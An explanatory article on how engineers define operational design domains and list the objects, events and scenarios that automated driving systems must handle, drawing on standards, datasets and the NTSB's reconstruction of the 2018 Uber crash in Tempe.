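# Listing and counting the objects, events and scenarios an autonomous system must handle

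## What has to be listed before an autonomous system can be tested

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each action. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, but ships, aircraft and mining trucks can also be autonomous. Before engineers can test such a machine or argue that it is safe, they have to list the conditions it will work in, the things around it, what those things may do, and how all of these can combine. Standards bodies, government agencies and researchers have published such lists for road vehicles.

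An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the industry's scale from Level 0 to Level 5, reserves the term for Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system works only within stated limits, and a person must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system also works only within stated limits, but it handles its own failures. A Level 5 system has no such limits.

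### One street and what an engineer reads from it

Suppose an ADS is driving at dusk, in light rain, down a two-lane city street with a speed limit of 50 km/h. A delivery van stands half on the pavement with its hazard lights flashing. A cyclist is riding ahead of the ADS near the kerb and will soon have to go around the van. Further on, a traffic light is green, and a woman with a pushchair is waiting to cross.

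The type of road, the speed limit, the dusk and the rain are conditions. The conditions under which a developer intends an ADS to operate make up its operational design domain (ODD). If the developer has ruled out rain, the ADS should not be driving on this street. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also counts the vehicle's own state among the conditions, including its speed, its computing capability and what its sensors can perceive. DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, traces the definition to a 2016 US Department of Transportation text. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) criticizes SAE's definition for not relating the ODD to the operational domain, the conditions a vehicle actually meets. The two can differ, for example when a developer specifies light rain and the rain turns heavy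 halfway down the street.

The van, the cyclist, the woman, the pushchair and the traffic light are objects. An ADS must both detect objects and classify them in order to predict what will happen next. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University points out in *Object Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that pedestrians, unlike bushes, tend to walk into the road.

Then the light turns amber, the van's door opens, and the cyclist moves out. ISO defines an event as an "occurrence at a point in time", such as a tree falling on the street 50 metres ahead or a traffic light turning green. The definition fits the light better than the cyclist, whose move around the van takes several seconds. Engineers also call such short developments events, so anyone who counts them needs a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. Object and event detection and response (OEDR) means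 noticing objects and events and reacting to them properly. On this street, it would include expecting the cyclist to move out and leaving room.

A scenario puts these pieces in time order to describe how a traffic situation develops, including the surroundings, the other road users and their actions. In one scenario, the ADS follows the cyclist at 20 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, the cyclist moves out, the van's door opens and the ADS brakes. Changing the gap to 8 metres makes it a different scenario. Because the possible variants are endless, engineers group them into scenario types, whose members they treat as alike for testing or counting. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2020), in *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, call these types "scenario categories". They describe scenarios quantitatively and categories, such as "lead vehicle braking", qualitatively.

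A taxonomy arranges classes in a hierarchy, with "delivery van" under "van" and "van" under "vehicle". An ontology adds the properties of things and the relations between them, for example, that a van has doors and that people step out through them.

Coverage and completeness are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of an already defined set that the tests or the data contain, while completeness is the degree to which the set itself contains everything relevant in the world. If a team has listed 400 scenario types and tested 380 of them, its coverage is 95 percent, even if real streets produce another 50 types that nobody on the team thought of. De Gelder and Op den Camp draw the relation as overlapping areas. The real world is the largest, the ODD and the set of known scenarios each take up part of it, and test cases come only from the overlap between those two. Ideally the ODD would lie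 wholly inside the set of known scenarios. Where it does not, the vehicle may drive in situations for which no one has written a test, and the coverage figure does not include them.

Finally, the lists support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for ADS, which, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), are based on safety cases. Manufacturers must show that their ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written about the draft regulations, the law firm Sidley says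 a manufacturer uses the safety case to demonstrate that it has identified the hazards, reduced them, and validated the system for its intended scope. A manufacturer can hardly do that without first listing what the scope contains.

### The four axes of Koopman and Fratrik

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, a short workshop paper by Koopman and Frank Fratrik (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, volume 2301, January 2019), begins with the problem of testing machine-learning components. Engineers can trace each requirement of traditional software to a test, but a machine-learning component gets its behaviour from training data, which leaves no design to trace. The developer must therefore at least ensure that the training data and the tests cover all relevant operating conditions.

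US government guidance from 2017 gave a short list of conditions: roadway types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience with a variety of projects, the "other" constraints could be extensive and hard to write down without a lot of practice. They wanted to start a public master list so that no team would overlook a problem someone else already knew about.

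Koopman and Fratrik arranged their list along four axes. The first two are the ODD and OEDR. The third is maneuvers, the actions the vehicle initiates, such as turning or changing lanes. Here they also include refuelling, car washes, self-tests at start-up, and a move to a new owner or region. The fourth, fault management, covers how the system handles its own limits and failures. Its entries include bald tires, insects smashed on a sensor, outdated maps, and gaps in the training data.

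The axes come from a US government report, *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018). (Koopman and Fratrik give its report number but credit it to other authors, in a reference that confuses it with a study of medical conditions and driving.) Thorn and colleagues treat each axis as a checklist and build a test by choosing from all four. In their worked example, the maneuver is a low-speed merge. The ODD entries are a straight, flat arterial road with lane markers, a speed limit of 72 km/h, normal traffic, dry weather and daylight. The OEDR entry is to detect and respond to vehicles in front, beside and behind, and the failure entry is empty. These entries only outline the test, and before anyone can run it, someone has to specify the position of the sun and the speeds and starting positions of the other cars. If the test includes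 a failure, they also have to specify which one and when, for instance unplugging the GPS antenna after the car has started moving and before it begins to change lanes.

Koopman and Fratrik require developers to deal with every combination of entries across the four axes, either by ensuring that the system handles it appropriately or by declaring it outside the intended operation. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. Exposure is how often a system meets a given condition, object or event per mile, hour or encounter. Even when exposure is low, a large fleet can meet the event often. Most drivers would never see something that happens once in ten million kilometres, but a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would meet it about every five days.

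Developers still have work to do on combinations they declare out of scope. De Gelder and Op den Camp consider test cases outside the ODD unnecessary, because no one expects the system to respond there. Koopman and Fratrik, however, want the developer to ensure that the system can recognise when it has left its ODD and limit the danger. Their rule is better for a vehicle already on the road when the rain gets heavier. ISO also gives leaving the ODD as an example of a situation that needs a response.

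Koopman and Fratrik acknowledge in a footnote that the axes have "coupling", meaning that they are not independent. They kept these axes because they matched existing terminology, and left a cleaner set to future work. The axes overlap on sensors, since the minimum light that a camera needs is among the ODD factors and sensor capabilities appear again under fault management. Some events also make sense only if the ODD includes the objects involved, so a system that never meets farm animals needs no entry for a herd crossing the road. Thorn and colleagues even make objects one of the main headings of their ODD. Multiplying the lengths of the four lists would therefore count some situations twice and include others that cannot occur.

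The authors call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They add that getting every item on it right would still not establish safety, since each vehicle also needs an evaluation of its own design and intended use. Their evidence is professional experience, and the paper gives no procedure for finding missing items or estimate of how many there might be. The list works as a check against forgetting what is already known, which is the main use they claim for it.

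### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 approaches the same problem by starting from hazards. It deals with vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken, for example because a sensor cannot make out what is in front of it. Its companion, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. Koopman and Fratrik's fault axis covers both kinds of problem.

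A central term in the standard is the triggering condition, a circumstance in the surroundings that makes a system behave dangerously without any fault. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a highway road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever led to that mistake. It is separate from the system's own weakness, such as inaccurate perception, and the danger arises only when both are present. In another of ISO's examples, the defect is an omission from the specification. Nobody listed an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot handle it.

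The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the designers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) explains the areas from the preliminary 2019 edition, and the 2022 edition still uses four.

| Area | Known to the designers? | Handled safely? | What developers do |
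|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Show that the system copes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Change the system or restrict its use |
| 3 | No | No | Search by analysis, simulation and driving |
| 4 | No | Yes | Nothing; the process does not look for these |

Scenarios move between the areas as the work goes on. Becker and colleagues used the categories in a US database of fatal crashes to look for triggering conditions in a generic highway system. Such a system may follow the car in front where lane markings are poor, and the researchers saw from the crash categories that this car might swerve. For a designer who has never considered a swerving lead car, the scenario is in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when the designer thinks of it, and to Area 1 when the designer has added a remedy, perhaps a check of the lead car's path against landmarks, and shown that it works. A scenario can also move back, because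 a software update can invalidate earlier test results, as Thorn and colleagues warn.

The industry experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that developers are unlikely ever to empty Area 3. This is a judgment, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove it wrong. The standard therefore sets a weaker requirement. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the standard's argument rests on proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and on a sufficiently low likelihood of it meeting unknown, unsafe ones.

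"Known" in this scheme means known to the designers of one system. A hazardous scenario that is unknown to one company (Area 3) may have been known to a competitor (Area 2) for years. Koopman and Fratrik's shared list is meant for these cases, but it can do little about hazards that nobody has met yet.

### Three difficulties that need different remedies

Listing everything an autonomous system must handle is difficult partly because its environment changes. Adee, in a thesis on automated driving, calls an intricate environment that keeps changing an "open context". Road works move the lanes, legislatures amend traffic laws, and new kinds of vehicle appear, so even a complete list would go out of date. More searching and continued observation after release reduce the gaps, but neither can show a developer that none remain.

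Dividing the world into types is a separate problem, which would remain even if the world never changed. De Gelder and Op den Camp describe a balance between generic categories, which contain very varied scenarios, and specific ones, which contain little variety. The cyclist and the van could be one instance of "road user goes around an obstacle", a type that a team might mark as covered after a single test. Splitting that type by road user, obstacle, weather and light would produce dozens. Their own scheme relies heavily on judgment. They suggest treating a large roundabout as several junctions and a small one as a single thing. They abandoned a numerical scale for lighting because measurements at a junction with street lamps had varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with the position under a lamp, and they sorted by time of day and artificial light instead. Their categories may also overlap,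 so that one scenario belongs to several. A count of scenario types therefore means little without the rule used to divide them, and that rule cannot be found by collecting more driving data.

Even when a list is finite and everyone accepts its types, its items may combine in too many ways to test. Thorn and colleagues concluded that the variability of conditions and objects may make complete testing intractable, and they proposed choosing tests by risk. Any such choice leaves out some combinations, which may be dangerous even when their parts seem harmless. An ADS might cope with dusk, rain and cyclists separately but lose sight of a cyclist when a wet road reflects a van's flashing lights at dusk. Koopman and Fratrik said an essential next step was to find ways of managing the number of combinations without missing such effects.

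## Defining the conditions of operation

A written ODD is usually a table or a page of structured text. The developer states which road types, weather, traffic and other conditions the system can handle. The headings come from published taxonomies.

### The published taxonomies

Thorn and colleagues sort the conditions under six headings in their US report. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which the British standards body BSI published as PAS 1883, uses three. Scenery covers whatever does not move, environmental conditions are mainly weather and light, and dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle itself. The list is no shorter, because each heading has many levels beneath it. Standing water, for example, is on the fifth level, below scenery, drivable area, surface and surface conditions.

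Similar items can also fall into different categories. Connectivity has its own heading in the American report, while Khastgir puts it under environmental conditions. Khastgir classes a parked van as a dynamic element but refuse collection as a temporary road structure. Anyone comparing two ODDs based on different taxonomies has to match them item by item.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, keeps Khastgir's three headings and much of the structure below them. It gives air temperature, which Khastgir had left optional, its own entry and adds rules for writing down the ODD. The first edition is still current. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the ISO standard and removed the content that the standard superseded. The 2020 text is therefore out of date as a specification, but its thresholds and sample ODDs still illustrate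 the method.

AVSC (2020), an American industry consortium, wrote its lexicon for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, mainly to help manufacturers explain an ODD to passengers, road operators and regulators, who cannot work out the complete ODD by testing the vehicle themselves. AVSC advises against starting from road classes such as "arterial" or "collector", because authorities apply these labels inconsistently. It recommends that developers map the actual routes, record their features and local weather, and test the vehicle there to find out what it must avoid before writing the description. The resulting description covers specific streets that someone can inspect, rather than "urban roads" in general, but developers must repeat the work for each new city.

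OpenODD, from the automotive standards association ASAM, is a format for writing ODDs that software can read. Version 1.0.0 came out in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet, as structured text or in the language they use for test scenarios, and convert it between these forms.

| Source | Top-level headings | Main purpose | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn and colleagues | Physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, environmental conditions, connectivity, zones | Outlining tests | 2018 report |
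| Khastgir | Scenery, environmental conditions, dynamic elements | Specifying an ODD for trials and safety cases | 2020; replaced by a guide in 2025 |
| ISO 34503 | The same three | Specifying an ODD, with rules for its format | First edition, 2023 |
| AVSC | Weather, road surface, roadway infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, non-static roadside objects, connectivity | Explaining an ODD to outsiders | April 2020 |
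| ASAM OpenODD | Those of the taxonomy in use | Exchanging and comparing ODDs by computer | 1.0.0, April 2025 |

### From a sentence to thresholds

Suppose a developer announces that its ADS drives on "urban roads up to 40 mph, no heavy rain". An engineer might start translating this into Khastgir's attributes as follows.

| Phrase | Attribute | Possible entry | Still to be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
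| Urban roads | Drivable area type | Distributor and minor roads; no motorways | Whether main roads through a town count |
| Up to 40 mph | Speed limit of the road, or speed of the vehicle | 64 km/h for both | Whether the vehicle may use faster roads at 40 mph |
| No heavy rain | Rainfall | Up to 7.6 mm/h | Over what time and area to average |
| (Not mentioned) | Snow, fog, light, road surface, road works, road users | None yet | Whether silence means yes or no |

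The taxonomy has no road type called "urban", so the engineer has to choose from the types it does list. The engineer also has to decide whether a maximum speed in the ODD applies to the ADS or to the traffic around it, because on a road with a 50 mph limit the ADS could keep to 40 while other cars came up behind it at 50. Some limits also depend on each other. Khastgir's example is a system that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only at 40 mph in rain. A checklist can't easily express such a rule, which is one reason to write the ODD as text.

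Definitions of heavy rain vary, even though meteorologists already measure rainfall. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that. AVSC's lower thresholds are almost the same, but it has no class above heavy. A system programmed to exclude only "heavy rain" would therefore stop the vehicle at 60 mm/h under AVSC's classes, but might let it continue under Khastgir's, where that rate is "violent". In an illustration of its format, ASAM sets the threshold for heavy rain at 5 mm/h, with drops larger than 1 mm.

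Writing "up to 7.6 mm/h" removes the confusion over names, but the measured rate still depends on the time interval and area used. If 6 mm of rain falls in ten minutes and then stops, the average for the hour is 6 mm/h, within the limit. The average for those ten minutes is 36 mm/h, nearly five times the limit. Khastgir therefore requires the developer to state the time interval and the area, and warns that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres. A car at 40 mph covers more than a kilometre in a minute, so even a one-minute reading from a rain gauge may describe weather the car has left behind. The scope of BSI's revised guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time.

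AVSC treats the wording of an ODD as a way to communicate with people. "Moderate rain" stands for how much the rain obstructs the sensors, and the vehicle need not measure rainfall. This makes engineering sense, because the vehicle depends on what its sensors can detect. But an outsider with a rain gauge cannot tell whether the vehicle was inside its ODD, and AVSC itself cautions that its terms may not suit an after-the-fact analysis of how an ADS should have behaved.

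Khastgir's taxonomy distinguishes standing water from flooding by cause but gives no depth for either. Standing water collects in a dip, whereas a road floods when water arrives faster than the drains can remove it. One of the sample ODDs comes from the Capri project, which held an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its checklist permits standing water and snow at "small depths only", while its text version permits standing water of any depth. Flooded roads have since led to a recall whose interim remedy narrowed the scope of operation.

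Another sample permits curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m. Literally, that means a radius under two millimetres, but the author presumably meant a radius of at least 500 metres. A person would probably guess the intention, but software comparing the entry with a road map would find no curves that qualified.

Temporary works are also hard to define. Khastgir lists road works, site detours, refuse collection and temporary signs, but "road works" could cover both a few cones around a manhole and a diversion into the oncoming lane. AVSC says that long-term works on a mapped route may justify revising the ODD, depending on their extent and duration, but it gives no figure for either. Works that appear overnight may be in place before anyone has revised the ODD.

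Khastgir classes more than 2,000 lux as day, less than 1 lux as night, and everything between as low ambient light. AVSC puts an overcast day at about 1,075 lux and twilight at about 11, so both would count as low ambient light. An ODD limited to "day" in Khastgir's sense would therefore exclude an overcast noon. Light can also change class several times along one street, so on a brighter day the car might leave its ODD under a railway bridge and re-enter it on the other side.

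### Listing what is permitted or what is excluded

The developer's sentence permits "urban roads" and excludes "heavy rain", but it leaves open whether anything it doesn't mention, such as fog or horses, is allowed. ASAM's early concept paper for OpenODD resolves this with a setting for the whole document. In restrictive mode, anything not mentioned is outside the ODD, so a blank ODD allows nothing. In permissive mode, anything not mentioned is inside the ODD, so a blank ODD allows everything in the taxonomy.

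The choice between a restrictive and a permissive ODD matters most for items nobody thought of. If a company introduced a knee-high delivery robot that travels along the carriageway, the taxonomy would have no entry for it, so no ODD would mention it. The robot would clearly be outside a restrictive ODD. ASAM cites the British scenario project MUSICC's reasoning that an ADS is unlikely to have been designed specifically for a feature its designers did not foresee. Under a permissive ODD, the robot's status would be unclear, because "everything not excluded" may mean everything in the taxonomy or everything in the world. ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the default but lets individual statements include or exclude things as convenient.

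A restrictive list can become very long, so authors shorten it by permitting whole classes. Khastgir requires a developer who names a broad class to take responsibility for everything in it, even where the ODD does not mention the details. That is a reasonable rule, but broad classes make the list less strict because they can include new kinds of objects. If the ODD permits "vehicles", for example, the delivery robot may count as one.

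The list also does not help if the vehicle misidentifies what it encounters. An ADS that misclassifies the robot as a litter bin will drive on as normal, whichever mode its developer chose. But restrictive mode makes clear who is responsible for the gap, because the developer never claimed that the system could handle such robots.

ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only that a definition be complete relative to the taxonomy in use, with every attribute marked as inside or outside the operating conditions. A definition that meets this standard can still miss conditions that the taxonomy leaves out.

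### Recognising that the ODD has ended

According to ISO 34503, no real operational design domain (ODD) will cover every condition at the place of use, so the system needs a way to bring itself to safety when it leaves the ODD. The standard distinguishes the target operational domain, the conditions in which people intend to use the vehicle, from the current operational domain, the conditions around it now. Developers can compare the ODD with the target domain before deployment, but the comparison with current conditions has to continue while the vehicle is driving.

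ASAM gives an example of the first kind of comparison. Dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow are expected in a city, but no lorries. The vehicle's ODD covers light and medium traffic, sun and rain, and excludes cyclists. Traffic in the city reaches 60 km/h and the vehicle only 50, which is acceptable if the vehicle can cope with others driving faster. But the cyclists, dense traffic, fog and snow fall outside the ODD, so the vehicle may not drive itself there.

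ISO is less clear about how the two domains normally relate. In the same clause, it expects the target domain often to be larger than the ODD, which means the vehicle will meet conditions it was not designed for. A few paragraphs later, it expects the ODD generally to contain the target domain, which is what a city would want. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, attributes many misunderstandings to ambiguous definitions of this kind and proposes formal ones.

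Khastgir describes several responses for a vehicle that leaves its operating conditions while on the road. The ADS can switch to a reduced mode, for example by driving more slowly, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings the vehicle to a stable stop. A Level 3 system can ask the driver to take over. All of these take time, during which the vehicle may already be driving in conditions it can't handle. An ADS that can handle at most 7.6 mm/h of rain should therefore begin to respond in lighter rain, especially on a bridge with nowhere to pull in. Khastgir allows for this by letting the vehicle act when a change is imminent.

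Some limits are easier to detect than others. A vehicle can compare its position with a map to see whether it is about to leave a permitted area. It may have to infer rain from the state of its sensors or learn of it from a control centre, and it may have no reliable way to measure the depth of a puddle. AVSC therefore requires ODD limits to be stated in terms that the ADS can identify or infer. ASAM also wants every situation to count as either inside or outside the ODD. A vehicle with an uncertain reading must then err towards caution, and perhaps stop in live traffic for no reason, or towards leniency, and drive where nobody has shown that it is safe.

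ISO 34503 calls for tests outside the operational design domain (ODD) to ensure that nobody can misuse the system there. It also uses the ODD to identify scenarios at the boundary.

### Giving the conditions probabilities

An operational design domain (ODD) written as a set specifies which conditions are included, but not how common they are. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this is not enough for testing machine-learning systems, whose quality is measured by error rates. He gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94 percent, and reversing the numbers gives 86 percent. With dogs and cats in the ratio found in Germany, about three to four, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. The first two tests cover both classes, but not in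 realistic proportions.

He proposes attaching probabilities to an ontology. The ontology divides the ODD into classes of situations, and a probability distribution gives the frequency of each class. There are too many combinations of conditions to enter a probability for each by hand, so the modeller first enters the frequency of each condition by itself, using weather records or railway statistics, and then describes how the conditions depend on each other. An algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations from these inputs.

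Suppose it is cold 40 percent of the time and snows 10 percent of the time. If the two were independent, it would be warm and snowing 6 percent of the time. If the modeller adds the rule that it never snows when it is warm, the algorithm must place all the snow in cold weather. The result is 10 percent cold with snow, 30 percent cold without snow and 60 percent warm without snow, which preserves the original frequencies of cold and snow.

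Looser relations need more work. Temperature tends to follow a daily curve, low at night and high around noon. Among the joint distributions that preserve the separate frequencies of temperature and time, the algorithm chooses the one closest to this curve. This is a standard mathematical problem called optimal transport. A noise setting then loosens the relation to allow for the occasional cold noon. The result is a Bayesian network, which draws conditions one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier draws. Testers can use it to generate test cases in realistic proportions.

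Testers can also use the model to decide when to stop. Wiesbrock uses a standard estimate for the number of test cases, n ≥ (z/d)² · p, where p is the measured failure rate, d is the permitted margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability with a measured failure rate of 0.04 percent and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, a team would need about 6,100 test cases. For 99.9999 percent, with the failure rate and margin reduced in proportion, it would need about 6.1 million. Wiesbrock therefore recommends generating the tests in simulation.

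A failure rate averaged over realistic conditions can hide a serious weakness. In one example, a system overlooks people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet its average failure rate is about the required level. Testers can check for this by fixing one condition, here skin colour, and drawing all the others from the model. The same method would produce enough tests for a rare kind of weather, but only if someone has listed it.

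Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway. The model generates weather, tracks of three to seven sections, signals, a station, a wood and two roads crossing the line, then adds a train and two cars. Many of its frequencies are uniform, and the cars do not slow down as they approach the crossing. The model produces plausible scenes, and an earlier research project used a rudimentary version to prepare tests for detecting objects on railways. Wiesbrock shows that such a model can be built, but leaves a detailed trial and a comparison with conventional methods to future work, and so has not yet shown that it finds more faults.

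The method also cannot test a condition that is missing from the ontology, because that condition has probability zero and will never appear, however many cases the team generates. Wiesbrock assumes an ontology that covers the whole ODD, and he concedes that there is hardly any systematic way to divide it finely enough that the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class.

### Railways, ships and mines

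The railway model also shows which parts of a road taxonomy apply to rail. Weather, visibility and the position of the sun carry over almost unchanged, because fog impairs cameras on a train as it does on a car. Wiesbrock replaces lanes and junction types with the length and curvature of track sections, the location of signals along the line and the space around the track that must stay clear. Because a train cannot steer, this space is far easier to describe than everywhere a car might go.

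Wind, fog and connectivity also apply to ships, but the drivable area becomes navigable water, whose limits change with the tide and with how deep the loaded ship sits. Waves and currents replace the road surface, and buoys and shipping lanes replace signs and lane markings. Leaving the ODD is also harder to handle, because a car can usually stop at the roadside, while a ship drifts once its engine is off. Its safe state may therefore require an anchor or enough power to hold position. Shipping engineers often use the term "operational envelope", which also covers how the automation shares tasks with people on board or ashore.

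The operational design domain (ODD) of a mining truck includes the gradient, width and surface of the road, as a car's does, but dust is a much larger problem, and loading and dumping areas replace junctions. Pedestrians and private cars are mostly left out because the mine controls who may enter the area where the trucks drive themselves. The mine operator can also change the surroundings to fit the ODD by grading a rough haul road or spraying a dusty one with water, which the developer of a car for public streets can seldom do.

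## Listing the objects

After defining the operating conditions, developers list the objects that the ADS must recognise in them. Each entry is an object class, such as "pedestrian" or "bus", which the ADS uses to predict movement and choose a response. According to Koopman and Fratrik, the prediction might involve a probability distribution. For example, a system might give a pedestrian at the kerb a one-in-ten chance of stepping out. Even objects of the same size in the same place can need different responses. A car can drive over an empty plastic bag, but it should brake for a small dog.

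### The 2019 list and the driving datasets

Koopman and Fratrik list ten object factors. Three are abilities: detecting and classifying everything relevant, setting sensor thresholds so that the car neither brakes for a bouncing drink can nor misses a stationary vehicle, and estimating what other road users can do, such as how hard the car in front can brake. The other seven are groups of objects.

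Public driving datasets contain much shorter lists. Researchers use these collections of labelled sensor recordings to train and compare detectors. One of the best known, *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, selected from drives in Boston and Singapore. Annotators sorted the objects into 23 classes, but the detection benchmark scores detectors on only ten of them. The table lists those ten beside the seven groups.

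| Group in the 2019 list | Examples | Nearest classes in the nuScenes benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent obstacles | Kerbs, trees, bridges | None |
| Temporary obstacles | Spills, floods, fallen power lines | Traffic cone, barrier |
| People | Cooperative, malicious or unaware of the ADS | Pedestrian |
| People who may be unable to follow the rules | Children, injured or drunk people | Pedestrian |
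| Other vehicles | Human-driven or autonomous | Car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle |
| Other road users | Special-purpose vehicles, farm animals, parades | Construction vehicle |
| Other moving objects | Falling cargo, low-flying aircraft | None |

The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains how the researchers reduced 23 classes to ten. They merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian", and rigid and articulated buses into "bus". They marked nine classes as "void", including animals, debris, ambulances, wheelchairs and pushchairs. In the earlier street example, the benchmark would therefore include the woman waiting to cross but exclude her pushchair.

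According to the supplement, the researchers removed classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. This does not explain every case, since the class for things that people push or pull is also void, even though the *data card nuScenes* lists 24,605 boxes for it.

Class counts in other datasets vary widely. The figures below come from Caesar and colleagues, *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) and *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026). Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light and produce a cloud of points.

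| Dataset | Year | What the labels mark | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | 3D boxes | 8 |
| Cityscapes | 2016 | Camera images | 30 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 2017 | Camera images | 152 |
| BDD100K | 2017 | Camera images | 10 |
| Waymo Open | 2019 | 3D boxes; lidar points | 4; 23 |
| nuScenes | 2019 | 3D boxes | 23, reduced to 10 for scoring |
| SemanticKITTI | 2019 | Lidar points | 34, reduced to 19 for scoring |
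| Panoptic nuScenes | 2021 | Lidar points | Up to 32, reduced to 16 for scoring |
| DriveOSS | 2026 | Lidar points | 32, reduced to 19 plus "outlier" for scoring |

The numbers are not directly comparable, because datasets that label every point or pixel also need classes for the background, such as road and vegetation. Waymo's move from 4 classes to 23 shows how much the count depends on what the labels are for. A company's own class list may be longer than the lists in these research datasets.

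No list of object classes covers everything, however long it is. SemanticKITTI has "other-vehicle" and "other-ground" classes, both of which are scored. It also has an "other-object" class, which Yan and colleagues use for fixtures away from the road, such as benches and bus shelters, and leave out of their scoring. A detector can therefore do well on such benchmarks without handling the unscored objects, although a vehicle on the road still has to respond to them.

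### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data in its accident report HAR-19/03.

Uber's system had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". It predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the record of where it had been, and from a goal that depended on its class. The system usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, and it gave an "other" object no goal. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system treated "other" objects as static and did not consider them possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. Whenever the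 system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
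| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking across the road from left to right, but the system did not predict this until 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time it changed her class, it had no history to use and predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept a class long enough to build up some history, it used the goal associated with that class and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

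By the time the system recognised the danger, it could no longer steer around the woman as planned. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent reactions to false alarms. After that second, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, and in that case the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

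An accurate prediction could still have made a difference quite late. Based on the NTSB's speed figures, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the system predicted that a "bicycle" would continue along the left lane. The car needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's own braking limits.

Uber's list already included "pedestrian", but the system never classified Elaine Herzberg as one. The NTSB attributes this, and the system's wrong predictions of her path, to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system assigned such pedestrians no explicit goal. It could predict a crossing from their measured speed, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians.

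People at Uber knew that test vehicles would meet jaywalkers. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, including in jaywalking scenarios, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Yet the software's assumptions about what a pedestrian might do did not include jaywalking.

After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to count crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. Uber also stopped holding back emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, from 88 metres away, and braked in time. Because the simulation tested the changes together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

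### Classes with few examples

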